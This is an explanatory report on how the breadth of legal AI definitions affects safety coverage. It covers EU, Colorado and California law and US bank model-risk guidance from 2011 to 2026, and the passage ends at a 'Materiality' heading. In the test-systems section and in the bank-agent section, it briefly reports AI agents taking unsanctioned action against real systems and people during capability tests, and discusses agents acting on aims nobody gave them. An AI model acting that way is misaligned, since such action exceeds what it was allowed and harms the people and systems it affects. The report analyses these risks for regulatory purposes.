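# How broad or narrow legal definitions of AI affect safety coverage and compliance

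## What a legal definition of AI has to do

Laws on artificial intelligence apply only to the systems that fit a definition written into them, known as the scope definition. Until a company knows whether its software fits, it cannot know whether it has to test the software or report on it. The European Union, several American states and a number of other governments have written such definitions in the 2020s. Bank supervisors have used a similar definition since 2011, to identify the "models" that a bank must check.

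Legal definitions of AI vary widely in breadth. Some cover almost any program that turns data into a prediction or recommendation, while others cover only the few models that took the most computing power to train. A broad definition covers more of the dangerous systems, but also many harmless ones that use up attention and money. A narrow definition saves that effort but misses more of the dangerous systems, and it gives companies a reason to describe or redesign their products so that they fall outside it.

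### Scope and duties

A law's scope determines which systems it applies to, while its duties determine what companies must do, such as run tests, keep records or notify customers. Judging a law by its definition alone can therefore be badly misleading. The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" broadly enough to include e-mail spam filters and early medical expert systems. Yet the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The duties apply to a few smaller classes within the definition, chiefly prohibited practices, high-risk uses and some systems that must be disclosed as AI, so a firm that knows only that its product is an "AI system" can't yet tell whether it has any duties.

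*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Only 22% of the provisions it catalogues are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The careful definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where few legal duties depend on them.

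Legislators also tend to change scope and duties together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on May 14, 2026. The new law covers fewer systems. It also drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A California Assembly analysis described that state's 2025 frontier-model bill as both "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". If compliance costs fall after a change like that, the wording of the definition may have had little to do with it.

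### What makes a definition workable

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett drew up a list of requirements from EU and US legal principles. A legal definition, argues Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, should meet six of them:

- It must not be over-inclusive, meaning that it must not cover cases that need no regulation given the rule's objective. In EU law this follows from the principle of proportionality.
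- It must not be under-inclusive, meaning that it must not leave out cases the objective calls for. Otherwise the rule is ineffective.
- It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a given case falls inside. The EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague statutes both demand this.
- People without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to understand and apply it.
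- It should be practicable: deciding a case should take little effort and only information that people typically have.
- It should last, which means relying on features that technical progress is unlikely to change soon.

Schuett's first two requirements make sense only relative to a purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on rules that rely on poor proxies, illustrates this with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive because it also keeps out vehicles that burn no diesel. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. The article also defends some misfit between a rule and its purpose. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour prohibits some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but police can enforce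 it far more consistently than an order to drive safely. So it seems better to treat the two requirements as matters of degree, and Schuett concedes that his yes-or-no scoring is a simplification.

Schuett mainly argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. Existing definitions cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. Many compare AI with human intelligence, which is itself a disputed idea, or replace "intelligence" with an equally vague word such as "goal". Courts often interpret vague terms, but Schuett considers "AI" among the vaguest and says judges would face the same problem in defining it as legislators do.

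He argues that legislators should instead start from the risk they want to reduce and define its main causes: how developers build a system (the technical approach), what people use it for (the application) and what it can do (the capability). He scored each kind of definition against his own list.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
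| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Lasting | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

On Schuett's scoring, every kind of definition lets some dangerous systems through (second row). He proposes combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This reduces over-inclusion, but it also lets more dangerous systems through, because a system that fails to meet any one element falls outside the definition. Joining elements with "or" lets fewer dangerous systems through but increases over-inclusion.

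### Five ways to draw the line

Besides Schuett's three categories, statutes and proposals define what they cover by function and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That makes five types of definition.

A law can define AI by technique. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did this, covering software built with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I", a list that ran from machine learning to Bayesian estimation. Officials can easily check which technique a system uses, but companies can switch techniques almost as easily. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) recounts how seed producers made a similar switch when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar plants that were technically not "genetically modified".

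A legal definition can identify AI by its function. The AI Act as adopted covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Wording like this still applies when the techniques change. But "infers" could be read broadly or narrowly, which makes borderline systems hard to classify. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) examines this question, using credit scoring as its case.

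A law can define AI by its use. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", for example about a job, a loan or a home. This approach focuses effort on decisions that could hurt people if made badly. It fits general-purpose models less well, because they have no single use and may be dangerous before anyone uses them for a purpose the law lists.

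A definition can classify AI by capability. The AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Of the five approaches, this comes nearest to what people fear about advanced AI, but it is hard to apply. Developers generally cannot measure a capability until they have trained the model, and good tests of general ability are notoriously difficult to build, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out.

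A law can also define the AI it covers by training compute or developer size. California's law covers general-purpose models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. But compute stands in for capability, which stands in for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that stacked proxies like these drift away from their purpose. US export controls on supercomputers had this problem in the 1990s. Officials had to raise the speed threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up, and eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete.

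Whichever approach legislators choose, the definition has to refer to something an official can inspect. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) says every element of a definition should correspond to a feature that someone can observe or document. Similarly, California law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the statute's frontier definitions, taking into account how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

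### Breadth against depth: an invented example

Some invented numbers illustrate the drawback of a broad definition. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, 30 of them hazardous, and reviewers have 6,000 hours. Ten-hour reviews find 20% of the hazards in the systems reviewed, and 120-hour reviews find 80%.

| Rule | Systems covered | Hazardous ones covered | Hours per system | Share of hazards found | Hazards found |
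|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 600 | 29 | 10 | 20% | about 6 |
| Narrow | 50 | 20 | 120 | 80% | 16 |
| Broad with tiers | 600, of which 60 flagged | 29, of which 27 flagged | 2 for all, 80 more if flagged | 70% of those flagged | about 19 |

The broad definition covers 29 of the 30 hazardous systems, but reviewers overlook 23 of those. The narrow definition leaves out ten, yet reviewers still catch more hazardous systems under it. The last row adds tiering, which covers many systems but scales the duties to each one's importance or risk. Reviewers spend 1,200 hours screening all 600 systems for two hours each, then spend the other 4,800 hours on the 60 that look worst.

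This result depends mostly on the fixed budget. With 120 hours per system, reviewers under the broad rule find about 23 hazards, more than under either rival, but they need 72,000 hours in total. If each firm must pay for its own reviewers, a wider definition brings in more of them, and the case for a narrow one weakens. But this also adds to firms' expenses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls over-inclusion in frontier-model rules a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk.

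The narrow rule's advantage also depends on covering enough hazardous systems. Two-fifths of the systems it covers are hazardous, compared with about one in twenty under the broad rule. If it covered seven hazardous systems instead of twenty, it would find 5.6 of them, slightly fewer than the broad rule's 5.8. The two rules would also tie if the broad rule's ten-hour reviews found 55% of hazards. The tiered rule beats the narrow rule only if its two-hour screen flags at least 23 of the 29 hazardous systems.

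The table also gives every hazard equal weight. Finding 16 is a poor result if one of the ten systems outside the narrow definition could do more damage than the other 29 together.

### When relabelling pays

The example also assumes that companies leave their systems where they are. Relabelling means describing, classifying or redesigning a system so that it falls outside a scope definition while doing much the same job. For a company that cares only about money, it pays when

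compliance cost saved > chance of detection × penalty.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 per system, and a top fine of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. With a €35 million fine, a company would gain from passing off a covered system as something else only if it put the chance of detection below about 1.1%, which is the compliance cost divided by the fine. But the Act reserves its top fine for prohibited practices, and a regulator may ask for much less. At a fine of €1 million, the break-even chance is 40%. In Colorado, where the penalty is at most $20,000 per violation, the break-even chance depends on how many violations a court would count. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs $100,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, relabelling would save money on average if a court would count fewer than 50 violations.

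This assumes that the relabelling is illegal, which it often may not be. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A company might add a human who nominally makes the final decision, so that the system looks less autonomous. Or it might wrap a learned model in conventional rule-based software, which they call "reverse AI-washing". Neither change necessarily makes the system safer, and people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice even when the final decision is theirs. The company then has to weigh the chance that a court will reject its reading of the definition, and vague wording gives it more room to argue.

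Avoision of the AI Act is still mostly a prediction. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision because the law is so new, and they argue largely from precedent in other fields. A good precedent is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put a royalty on digital recorders but defined "digital musical recording" in a way that left out music stored on a computer's hard drive. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that when the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player, the court held that the Act did not apply. The judges accepted that any manufacturer could now escape the Act by passing the music through a computer first, which made the statute obsolete less than six years after its enactment.

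Narrow definitions are probably more vulnerable to this, because there are more ways to fall outside them. In the invented example, if the owners of fifteen of the twenty hazardous systems under the narrow rule moved them out of scope, even a perfect review of the remaining five would find fewer hazards than the shallow, broad review.

### Five test systems

Whether a definition is broad or narrow says little about which particular systems it catches. Five invented systems make that easier to see:

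- **System A** is a spreadsheet that applies a fixed interest formula.
- **System B** is a credit scorecard built with logistic regression, a statistical method that weights facts about an applicant according to past loans and turns the total into a probability of default.
- **System C** is a rules-based agent allowed to send payments. People wrote every rule, but nobody approves each transfer.
- **System D** is a small model distilled from a frontier model, which means that its developer trained it on the larger model's outputs. It runs as an autonomous software agent.
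- **System E** is an unreleased frontier model that its developer uses only in-house, for AI research.

The spreadsheet tests whether a definition covers too much. Colorado's bill excludes calculators by name, along with spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. The scorecard is a harder case because it can unfairly refuse credit to thousands of people, yet the European Commission lists logistic regression among the established methods whose systems can fall outside the AI Act's definition. The payments agent acts without supervision but has learned nothing, and drafters often conflate autonomy with learning. It can still lose a lot of money quickly if someone writes a bad rule.

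The last two systems matter most for alignment-relevant risk, the risk that a capable system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, or escapes their control. To do either, a system needs enough ability to find a course of action nobody planned and enough freedom to carry it out. The spreadsheet and the scorecard have neither, and the payments agent has only the freedom. The distilled agent and the in-house frontier model can have both. There is already some evidence of this risk. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

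The distilled agent may keep much of the larger model's skill while using a small fraction of its training compute, and a small company can run many copies. The in-house model has no customers to complain about it and may never reach a market, but it works with the code and experiments that shape its successors. Schuett doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute, and suggested naming the capabilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. A model doing AI research for its own developer is an obvious candidate for having that ability.

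Few definitions cover both the in-house model and the distilled agent. A threshold on training compute covers the model but will probably miss the agent, while a rule that begins when a product reaches the market does the reverse.

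## United States banks, 2011 to 2026: a broad definition of "model"

Bank supervisors had to decide which software to cover well before anyone drafted an AI law. Banks use statistics to choose borrowers, price securities and estimate potential losses, and they can lose a lot of money by trusting a bad estimate. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks how to manage this risk. Bankers call the document SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's covering letter. Banks worked under it for fifteen years, far longer than any company has worked under an AI statute.

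### What counted as a model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as any quantitative method or system that draws on statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) repeats the 2011 text almost word for word for banks under a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, though it generally exempts those with less than $1 billion in assets. Under both texts a model has three components:

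- The input component delivers data and assumptions.
- The processing component turns these into estimates.
- The reporting component translates the estimates into information that the business can use.

The definition doesn't require learning, autonomy or even a computer, so a model can be a neural network, a spreadsheet or a credit score that the bank buys from a vendor. Of the five types of definition in the previous section, this one is closest to a definition by function. It does mention techniques, but these include mathematical ones, so the list excludes very little.

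The definition also covers methods that rely on human judgment, as long as the output is a number. If three loan officers each rate a company's management from one to five, and a formula turns the ratings into a probability of default, the method is a model even though its inputs are opinions. It would not be a model if the officers wrote a paragraph of advice instead. A bank therefore can't escape the guidance by replacing its data with expert scores. A footnote adds that banks should have "a rigorous control process" for the more qualitative methods too, although these fall outside the guidance.

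The word "estimates" limits the definition most. The interest due on a fixed-rate loan is an exact amount, which a bank can get wrong only through a mistake in the arithmetic or the data. A forecast of next year's losses on the same loan is an estimate, and it can be wrong even if every calculation is right. The regulators didn't define the word, so banks had to decide for themselves which calculations counted as estimates.

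The broad definition makes sense because the regulators wanted to reduce "model risk", the harm that follows when people base decisions on model outputs that are wrong or misused. They attributed this risk mainly to errors in models and to people using sound models for something they do not suit, such as a new product or a changed market. Both problems can occur with a simple formula as easily as with a complicated one, although the regulators expected the risk to grow with complexity, uncertain inputs, wider use and larger consequences.

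### What the label triggered

When a bank classified something as a model, it was supposed to add it to a model inventory, a firm-wide list of models in use, in development or recently retired. An entry would give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks. The bank also had to document the model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it might fail.

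The most expensive duty was probably validation, an independent check that a model is soundly designed, performs as expected and stays within its limits. A credit scorecard like the one in System B illustrates the differences between its three parts.

Reviewers first evaluate conceptual soundness, which includes checking whether the theory behind the scorecard is valid and whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's current applicants. They may also change an input slightly to see whether the score changes a lot, which would suggest an unstable model.

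Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank starts using the scorecard. Staff check that the data still arrive correctly, that nobody has changed the code without permission and that the bank still uses the scores for their original purpose. They can compare the results with another model's. They should also track overrides, cases where loan officers ignore the score, because frequent overrides often mean the model needs rebuilding.

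Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expected about 400 defaults, but 600 occurred. If borrowers defaulted independently, the total would rarely differ from 400 by more than about 40. But in a recession many people lose their jobs at once, so the reviewer still has to work out whether the gap comes from a flawed model or a weak economy. According to the FDIC text, this kind of test is not mechanical and does not always give a clear answer.

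All three parts follow a principle that the regulators called "effective challenge", which means that objective and informed people should look for a model's weaknesses and be able to get them fixed. Reviewers need a reason to be critical, enough skill to find faults and enough standing in the bank to make others act. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until someone resolves them. The same principles apply to vendors' models, although a bank that can't see the code has to rely more on testing how the outputs change with different inputs.

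The regulators let banks scale all this to a model's importance, so a bank with few simple models could do much less than one that relied on complex models. Supervisors in Britain and Canada later set formal tiers, but the US regulators did not. The one minimum they set for every model was a yearly review.

### Models, tools and calculators

In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the number of models at large institutions was growing by 10 to 25% a year, which would double an inventory in about three to seven years. Part of this growth may reflect better record-keeping, as banks identified existing models they had not previously counted.

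Figures on cost are harder to interpret. The Bank Policy Institute's *Regulatory Publication and Review Under the Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction* (2025) is a letter to the three regulators from a lobby group for large banks. It cites the group's own survey, in which compliance staffing rose 62% after 2016 and managers spent 42% of their time on compliance by 2023. These figures cover all bank regulation, so they don't isolate the cost of SR 11-7. The survey also excluded ordinary risk management, giving credit underwriting as an example, and a bank could plausibly have counted validating a credit model as either compliance or ordinary risk management.

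The definition of "model" affects how much work a bank has to do. As an invented example, suppose a bank has 2,000 models, spends 40 hours on each annual review and gives every model a 300-hour validation every three years. This takes 280,000 hours a year, or about 175 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. If the bank no longer counted the 500 simplest as models, it would free 70,000 of those hours. But it could still free 62,500 hours by keeping the 500 in its inventory and giving each a five-hour annual check and a 30-hour validation every three years.

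SR 11-7 seems to allow this lighter treatment. Banks were supposed to match their effort to the stakes, and an annual review could simply confirm earlier work. So staff hours alone don't really explain why a bank would want a system off the list. No independent reviewer can hold up the launch of an unlisted system, and examiners are less likely to ask about it.

Banks commonly sort their quantitative software into models and several kinds of non-model. A "calculator" does fixed arithmetic. "Tool" is a vaguer label for software that supports a decision but, in the bank's view, doesn't estimate anything. "End-user computing" covers spreadsheets and small databases that employees build outside the IT department. SR 11-7 defines none of these non-model categories.

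Some of this sorting is legitimate. A spreadsheet that multiplies a balance by a contractual interest rate does not need validation by a statistician, and having a second person check the formula is enough. "Calculator" accurately describes that kind of software.

"End-user computing" describes who built the software and where it runs, not whether its output is an estimate. Using the label to add controls for spreadsheets does no harm, but a bank that uses it to skip validation is relabelling a model to avoid validating it. The FDIC text warns that spreadsheets and similar applications that employees build to produce estimates are "particularly prone to model risk".

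"Tool" is the most doubtful label. Suppose a bank's software ranks customers by a weighted risk score and passes the list to an employee, who decides what to do. Someone chose the weights, and the weights could be wrong. The bank might call this software a tool because a person makes the decision, but SR 11-7 has no exemption for human review and expressly includes models used for "informing business decisions". Yew and colleagues expect companies to do something similar under AI laws by adding a nominal human decision-maker.

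Under SR 11-7, the business unit that owns a model is responsible for promptly identifying new or changed models. This creates a conflict of interest when a team wants to launch quickly, because it has to report its own model for review. Internal auditors are supposed to check that the inventory is complete, which requires them to look beyond it, for example by picking a loan decision or a reserve figure and tracing which software produced it.

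Most of the sorting was probably honest, if only because so much bank software really is arithmetic. Testing this would require knowing how many systems banks removed from their inventories, which controls they kept on those systems, and how often the systems failed compared with validated ones. Banks don't routinely publish such records, and regulators treat examiners' findings as confidential. Comparing inventory sizes wouldn't settle the question either, because a variation of a model that needs its own validation gets its own entry, so ten similar credit models might be one entry at one bank and ten at another.

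### The London Whale's spreadsheets

The best-known argument against leaving out spreadsheets is based on trading losses at JPMorgan Chase. In early 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions, built by a London trader whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale, lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

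The office tracked its risk with value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. It exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012, and at the end of that month it switched to a new model that roughly halved the reported risk. JPMorgan told investors in April that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

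A JPMorgan task force investigated the losses and reported in January 2013 that the new model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, which employees updated by copying and pasting data from one to the next. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that went from 100 to 110, it calculated 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%. The error halved every measured movement and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. How much of the fall in VaR came from this error is less clear, because the new model also used a different method.

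SR 11-7's definition included this spreadsheet, as any sensible definition would have to, because it was the processing component of a model that estimated how much a large bank could lose. A rule that exempted spreadsheets would not have required anyone to check it.

But JPMorgan did treat it as a model. The bank's model reviewers examined and approved it in January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7. They had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, and the office had promised to automate it but never did. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the office. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before.

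So this was a failure of effective challenge, and a broader definition would not have helped. The regulators had warned in 2011 that the users of a model are less likely to question a result that favours them, and a lower VaR favoured an office that had just broken its limit. Even a correct figure might not have stopped the trades, since the office also exceeded several other risk limits that winter and spring and kept trading.

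### Guidance that worked like a rule

The Federal Reserve classed SR 11-7 as guidance, so it was not officially binding. Guidance tells banks what examiners expect, and an agency can issue it without the public consultation that a formal regulation needs. In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was nonetheless a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect.

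The GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that the Act covered SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve had never submitted to Congress. The Federal Reserve had replied that such letters only make its supervisory views transparent. GAO's lawyers considered this irrelevant because Congress had meant the Act to cover guidance documents as well. They found that SR 11-7 set expectations for banks' future policies and had a "substantial impact" on banks, since it could lead them to change their internal operations.

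This finding did not cancel the guidance, but it gave opponents a way to challenge it in Congress. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress has treated the publication of such an opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule. Members can then use a special procedure to overturn the rule, as Congress first did in 2018 with a different agency's guidance.

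The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby, describes how guidance can have consequences for banks without being law. Examiners rate each bank's management, and the institute says a poor rating can lead to limits on growth and higher deposit insurance premiums, sometimes for years. It also complains that examiners take a "best practice" from one bank and impose it on others. It wanted regulators to remind examiners that failing to follow guidance is not in itself an unsafe practice. The institute is describing its own members' regulators, but its account fits GAO's view that SR 11-7 changed what banks did. It also means that a bank tempted to relabel a model had to weigh the risk of a worse rating, which is harder to quantify than a fine.

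In April 2021 the regulators tried to settle a long-running argument over whether the software banks use to spot money laundering counts as a model. Many banks were unsure. Treating the software as a model could slow their response when criminals changed their methods, because they might have to revalidate it after each adjustment. In a joint statement, the regulators said that banks could decide case by case. A simple report that lists every cash transaction above a certain value, for example, need not be a model. Banks still had to manage the risk of a system even if they did not call it a model.

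The statement did not change the definition but gave banks more discretion in applying it. That probably helped with the simple reports. It helped less with software that scores customers by combining many signals, and two banks could still disagree about whether nearly the same product was a model.

### The campaign for repeal

By 2025 the argument was about AI. The Bank Policy Institute called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April of that year and had won some Republican support by November, according to the Risk.net article *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. Its March letter to the regulators had attacked the wider system of supervision by guidance. In October it made a more limited request, asking the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in a letter to narrow the scope of the guidance. *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated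 Regulatory Approach"* quotes the letter's call for "modernization of legacy model risk frameworks". The institute argued that the old frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, where delay is itself a safety risk.

In its October letter, the Institute said that applying SR 11-7 to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. Nine months is the worst case, so the typical delay could be much shorter. The figure also doesn't separate the time tools spent waiting in a queue from the time reviewers spent finding real faults. Some of the delay may also come from banks' own policies. SR 11-7 let banks use a model before full validation if data were lacking, as long as they told users and added other controls, and it allowed temporary exceptions to normal procedure.

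The Institute's explanation for the delays is only partly convincing. It argued that regulators had designed the framework for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, and for calculations of capital and liquidity. But the 2011 text also mentions underwriting, pricing and the management of clients' assets, and much of it is about uncertain estimates. The Institute's argument is stronger on testing. Back-testing compares a forecast with an outcome, but a reviewer has no such convenient comparison for a chatbot that gives two different, acceptable answers to the same question.

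The American Bankers Association, another trade group, wanted regulators to keep the guidance and update it. Its requests included a taxonomy of AI tools that would set the guidance's scope, according to *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*. Regulators, rather than banks, would then have classified the tools. This could have made relabelling harder, although a list of AI tools goes out of date quickly.

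Senior model-risk executives at US banks disagreed with the Bank Policy Institute and wanted to keep SR 11-7. Risk.net reported that they valued consistent supervision and auditing of models. They had a stake in the guidance because it gave their departments budgets and authority. But they also knew the validation work best, and the London Whale case suggests why authority mattered to them. A reviewer who wants to delay a profitable trading desk's model is in a stronger position if they can cite a regulator's guidance.

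On April 17, 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that defines "model" more narrowly and withdrew the 2021 statement on money laundering, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'* reports that banks welcomed the chance to prioritise their model reviews. SR 11-7 already allowed them to put more effort into important models, so their reaction suggests that examiners, or the banks' own cautious compliance staff, had applied it more uniformly than the text required.

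### Sorting the five test systems

For the first four systems, the table assumes that a bank covered by SR 11-7 uses them.

| System | A model under SR 11-7? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | Probably not | Exact arithmetic, no estimate |
| B: credit scorecard | Yes | Statistical estimate of default |
| C: rules-based payments agent | Mostly not | Makes payments, and need not estimate anything |
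| D: distilled agent | Unclear | Computes probabilities, but the bank uses its text and actions |
| E: in-house frontier model | No | Its developer is not a bank |

The spreadsheet would become a model if someone added an estimate of future interest rates or of how many customers will repay early. It would look almost the same on screen, so a bank has to keep checking spreadsheets it has already classified.

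The scorecard is the kind of system the regulators had in mind. A bank can apply all three parts of validation to it, and can eventually check its predictions against actual defaults.

The definition does not fully cover the payments agent. If one of the agent's rules uses a fraud score, the score is a model and needs validation. The rest of the agent could repeatedly send money to the wrong account without producing an estimate, so the full set of model duties would not apply to it. Banks have other controls on payments, and the footnote on qualitative methods might encourage a careful bank to add more.

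The distilled agent is harder to classify. If it runs on a language model, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, which is technically a quantitative estimate. But the bank uses the e-mail the agent writes or the trade it makes, rather than using those probabilities directly, and SR 11-7 covers qualitative inputs only if the output is quantitative. A bank could defend leaving the agent out to save time, though a cautious one would include it anyway. A blog post from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls SR 11-7 "always an awkward fit" for systems that depend on prompts, loops of tool use and a vendor's unannounced updates.

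Even if the bank included the agent, validation would cover only part of the alignment-relevant risk. The regulators pictured a model that produces a number and a person who then makes a decision. They worried that the number might be wrong or that the person might misuse it, and they did not consider software that acts on an aim nobody gave it. Some of the duties would still help, since monitoring might reveal that the agent was doing things outside its intended use, and risk staff would have the authority to restrict it. But back-testing can't show what an agent will do when it gets a new opportunity, such as access to another system.

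SR 11-7 applies only to banks, so it doesn't cover the in-house frontier model, but its approach would suit that system better than many AI laws do. A bank's duties began with development and internal use, whether or not it sold the model, and the inventory included unfinished models. A similar rule for AI companies could cover an unreleased frontier model from the start, if its definition of "model" did not require a numerical output.

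## The 2026 rewrite for United States banks: a narrower "model", with generative and agentic AI left out

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the guidance that replaced SR 11-7, which bankers call SR 26-2. The agencies kept the basic method of 2011, in which independent experts check a model's theory, its results and its performance over time. But they narrowed the definition of "model" and let banks check less important models much less thoroughly. They also left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal over several steps with limited human direction. Within two months, examiners were asking banks how they used AI in lending and sanctions checks, and whether the banks could switch it off.

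### The new wording

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a quantitative method counts as a model only if it is "complex" and draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into estimates. Much of this wording comes from the 2011 guidance.

| Element | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Any quantitative method, system or approach | Only a "complex" one |
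| Theory behind it | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical | Statistical, economic or financial |
| Expert opinions as inputs | Covered if the output is a number | Absent from the definition |
| Simple arithmetic | No express exclusion | Excluded |
| Deterministic rules | No express exclusion | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them |
| Generative and agentic AI | No express exclusion | Excluded |
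| Size of bank | No general minimum, though the FDIC mostly exempted banks under $1 billion | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | No fixed minimum |

The most important addition to the definition is probably the word "complex", which the agencies did not define. Suppose a bank forecasts next year's losses on car loans by multiplying the total balance by the average loss rate of the past five years. Under the 2011 definition, this was a model because its output is an estimate. Now the bank can reasonably call it simple arithmetic rather than a model. But if the balance is $20 billion and the loss rate turns out to be 2% instead of 1%, the forecast is $200 million too low.

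The agencies also list complexity, along with poor data and a large number of assumptions, among the things that make a model riskier. Complexity seems to fit better there than in the definition, because a definition that requires complexity can exclude a simple method before anyone asks how much money depends on it.

Removing the word "mathematical" matters less, since most of the mathematics a bank uses is also statistical or financial. The change might exclude from the definition software that estimates how long a cash van will take to reach each branch.

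The exclusion of simple arithmetic mostly confirms how banks already treated "calculators". It covers arithmetic like that "found within spreadsheets", but a spreadsheet that does more than simple arithmetic can still be a model. JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheets would still count as models because they applied statistical theory to estimate trading losses. However, a bank that classified each sheet separately might exclude the one with the faulty formula as simple arithmetic.

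The exclusion for deterministic rules applies only if no statistical or other theory underlies their design. A program that flags large cash deposits as possible money laundering is excluded if the bank took the threshold straight from a statute. If analysts instead chose the threshold from a statistical study of past cases, the bank can't rely on the exclusion, though the program still might not be a model, because a flag is not obviously an estimate. The exclusion settles the easy cases that the withdrawn 2021 statement on money laundering had left to banks, but customer-scoring software remains hard to classify.

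The $30 billion mark is less strict than a legal threshold. The agencies expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to banks above it, but a smaller bank may still need the guidance if it has many complex models or does unusual business. Most American banks are far below the mark. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year, according to its bulletin accompanying the rewrite, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

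The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote, and the only reason they gave was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Novelty is an odd reason for less scrutiny, because the agencies themselves say a model becomes riskier as it gets more complex and rests on more assumptions, and large language models are complex and rest on many assumptions. The better defence is that the old tests, especially back-testing, did not suit chatbots. On this view the agencies were postponing the problem until they had a suitable method, so it matters how long the exclusion lasts.

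### Materiality

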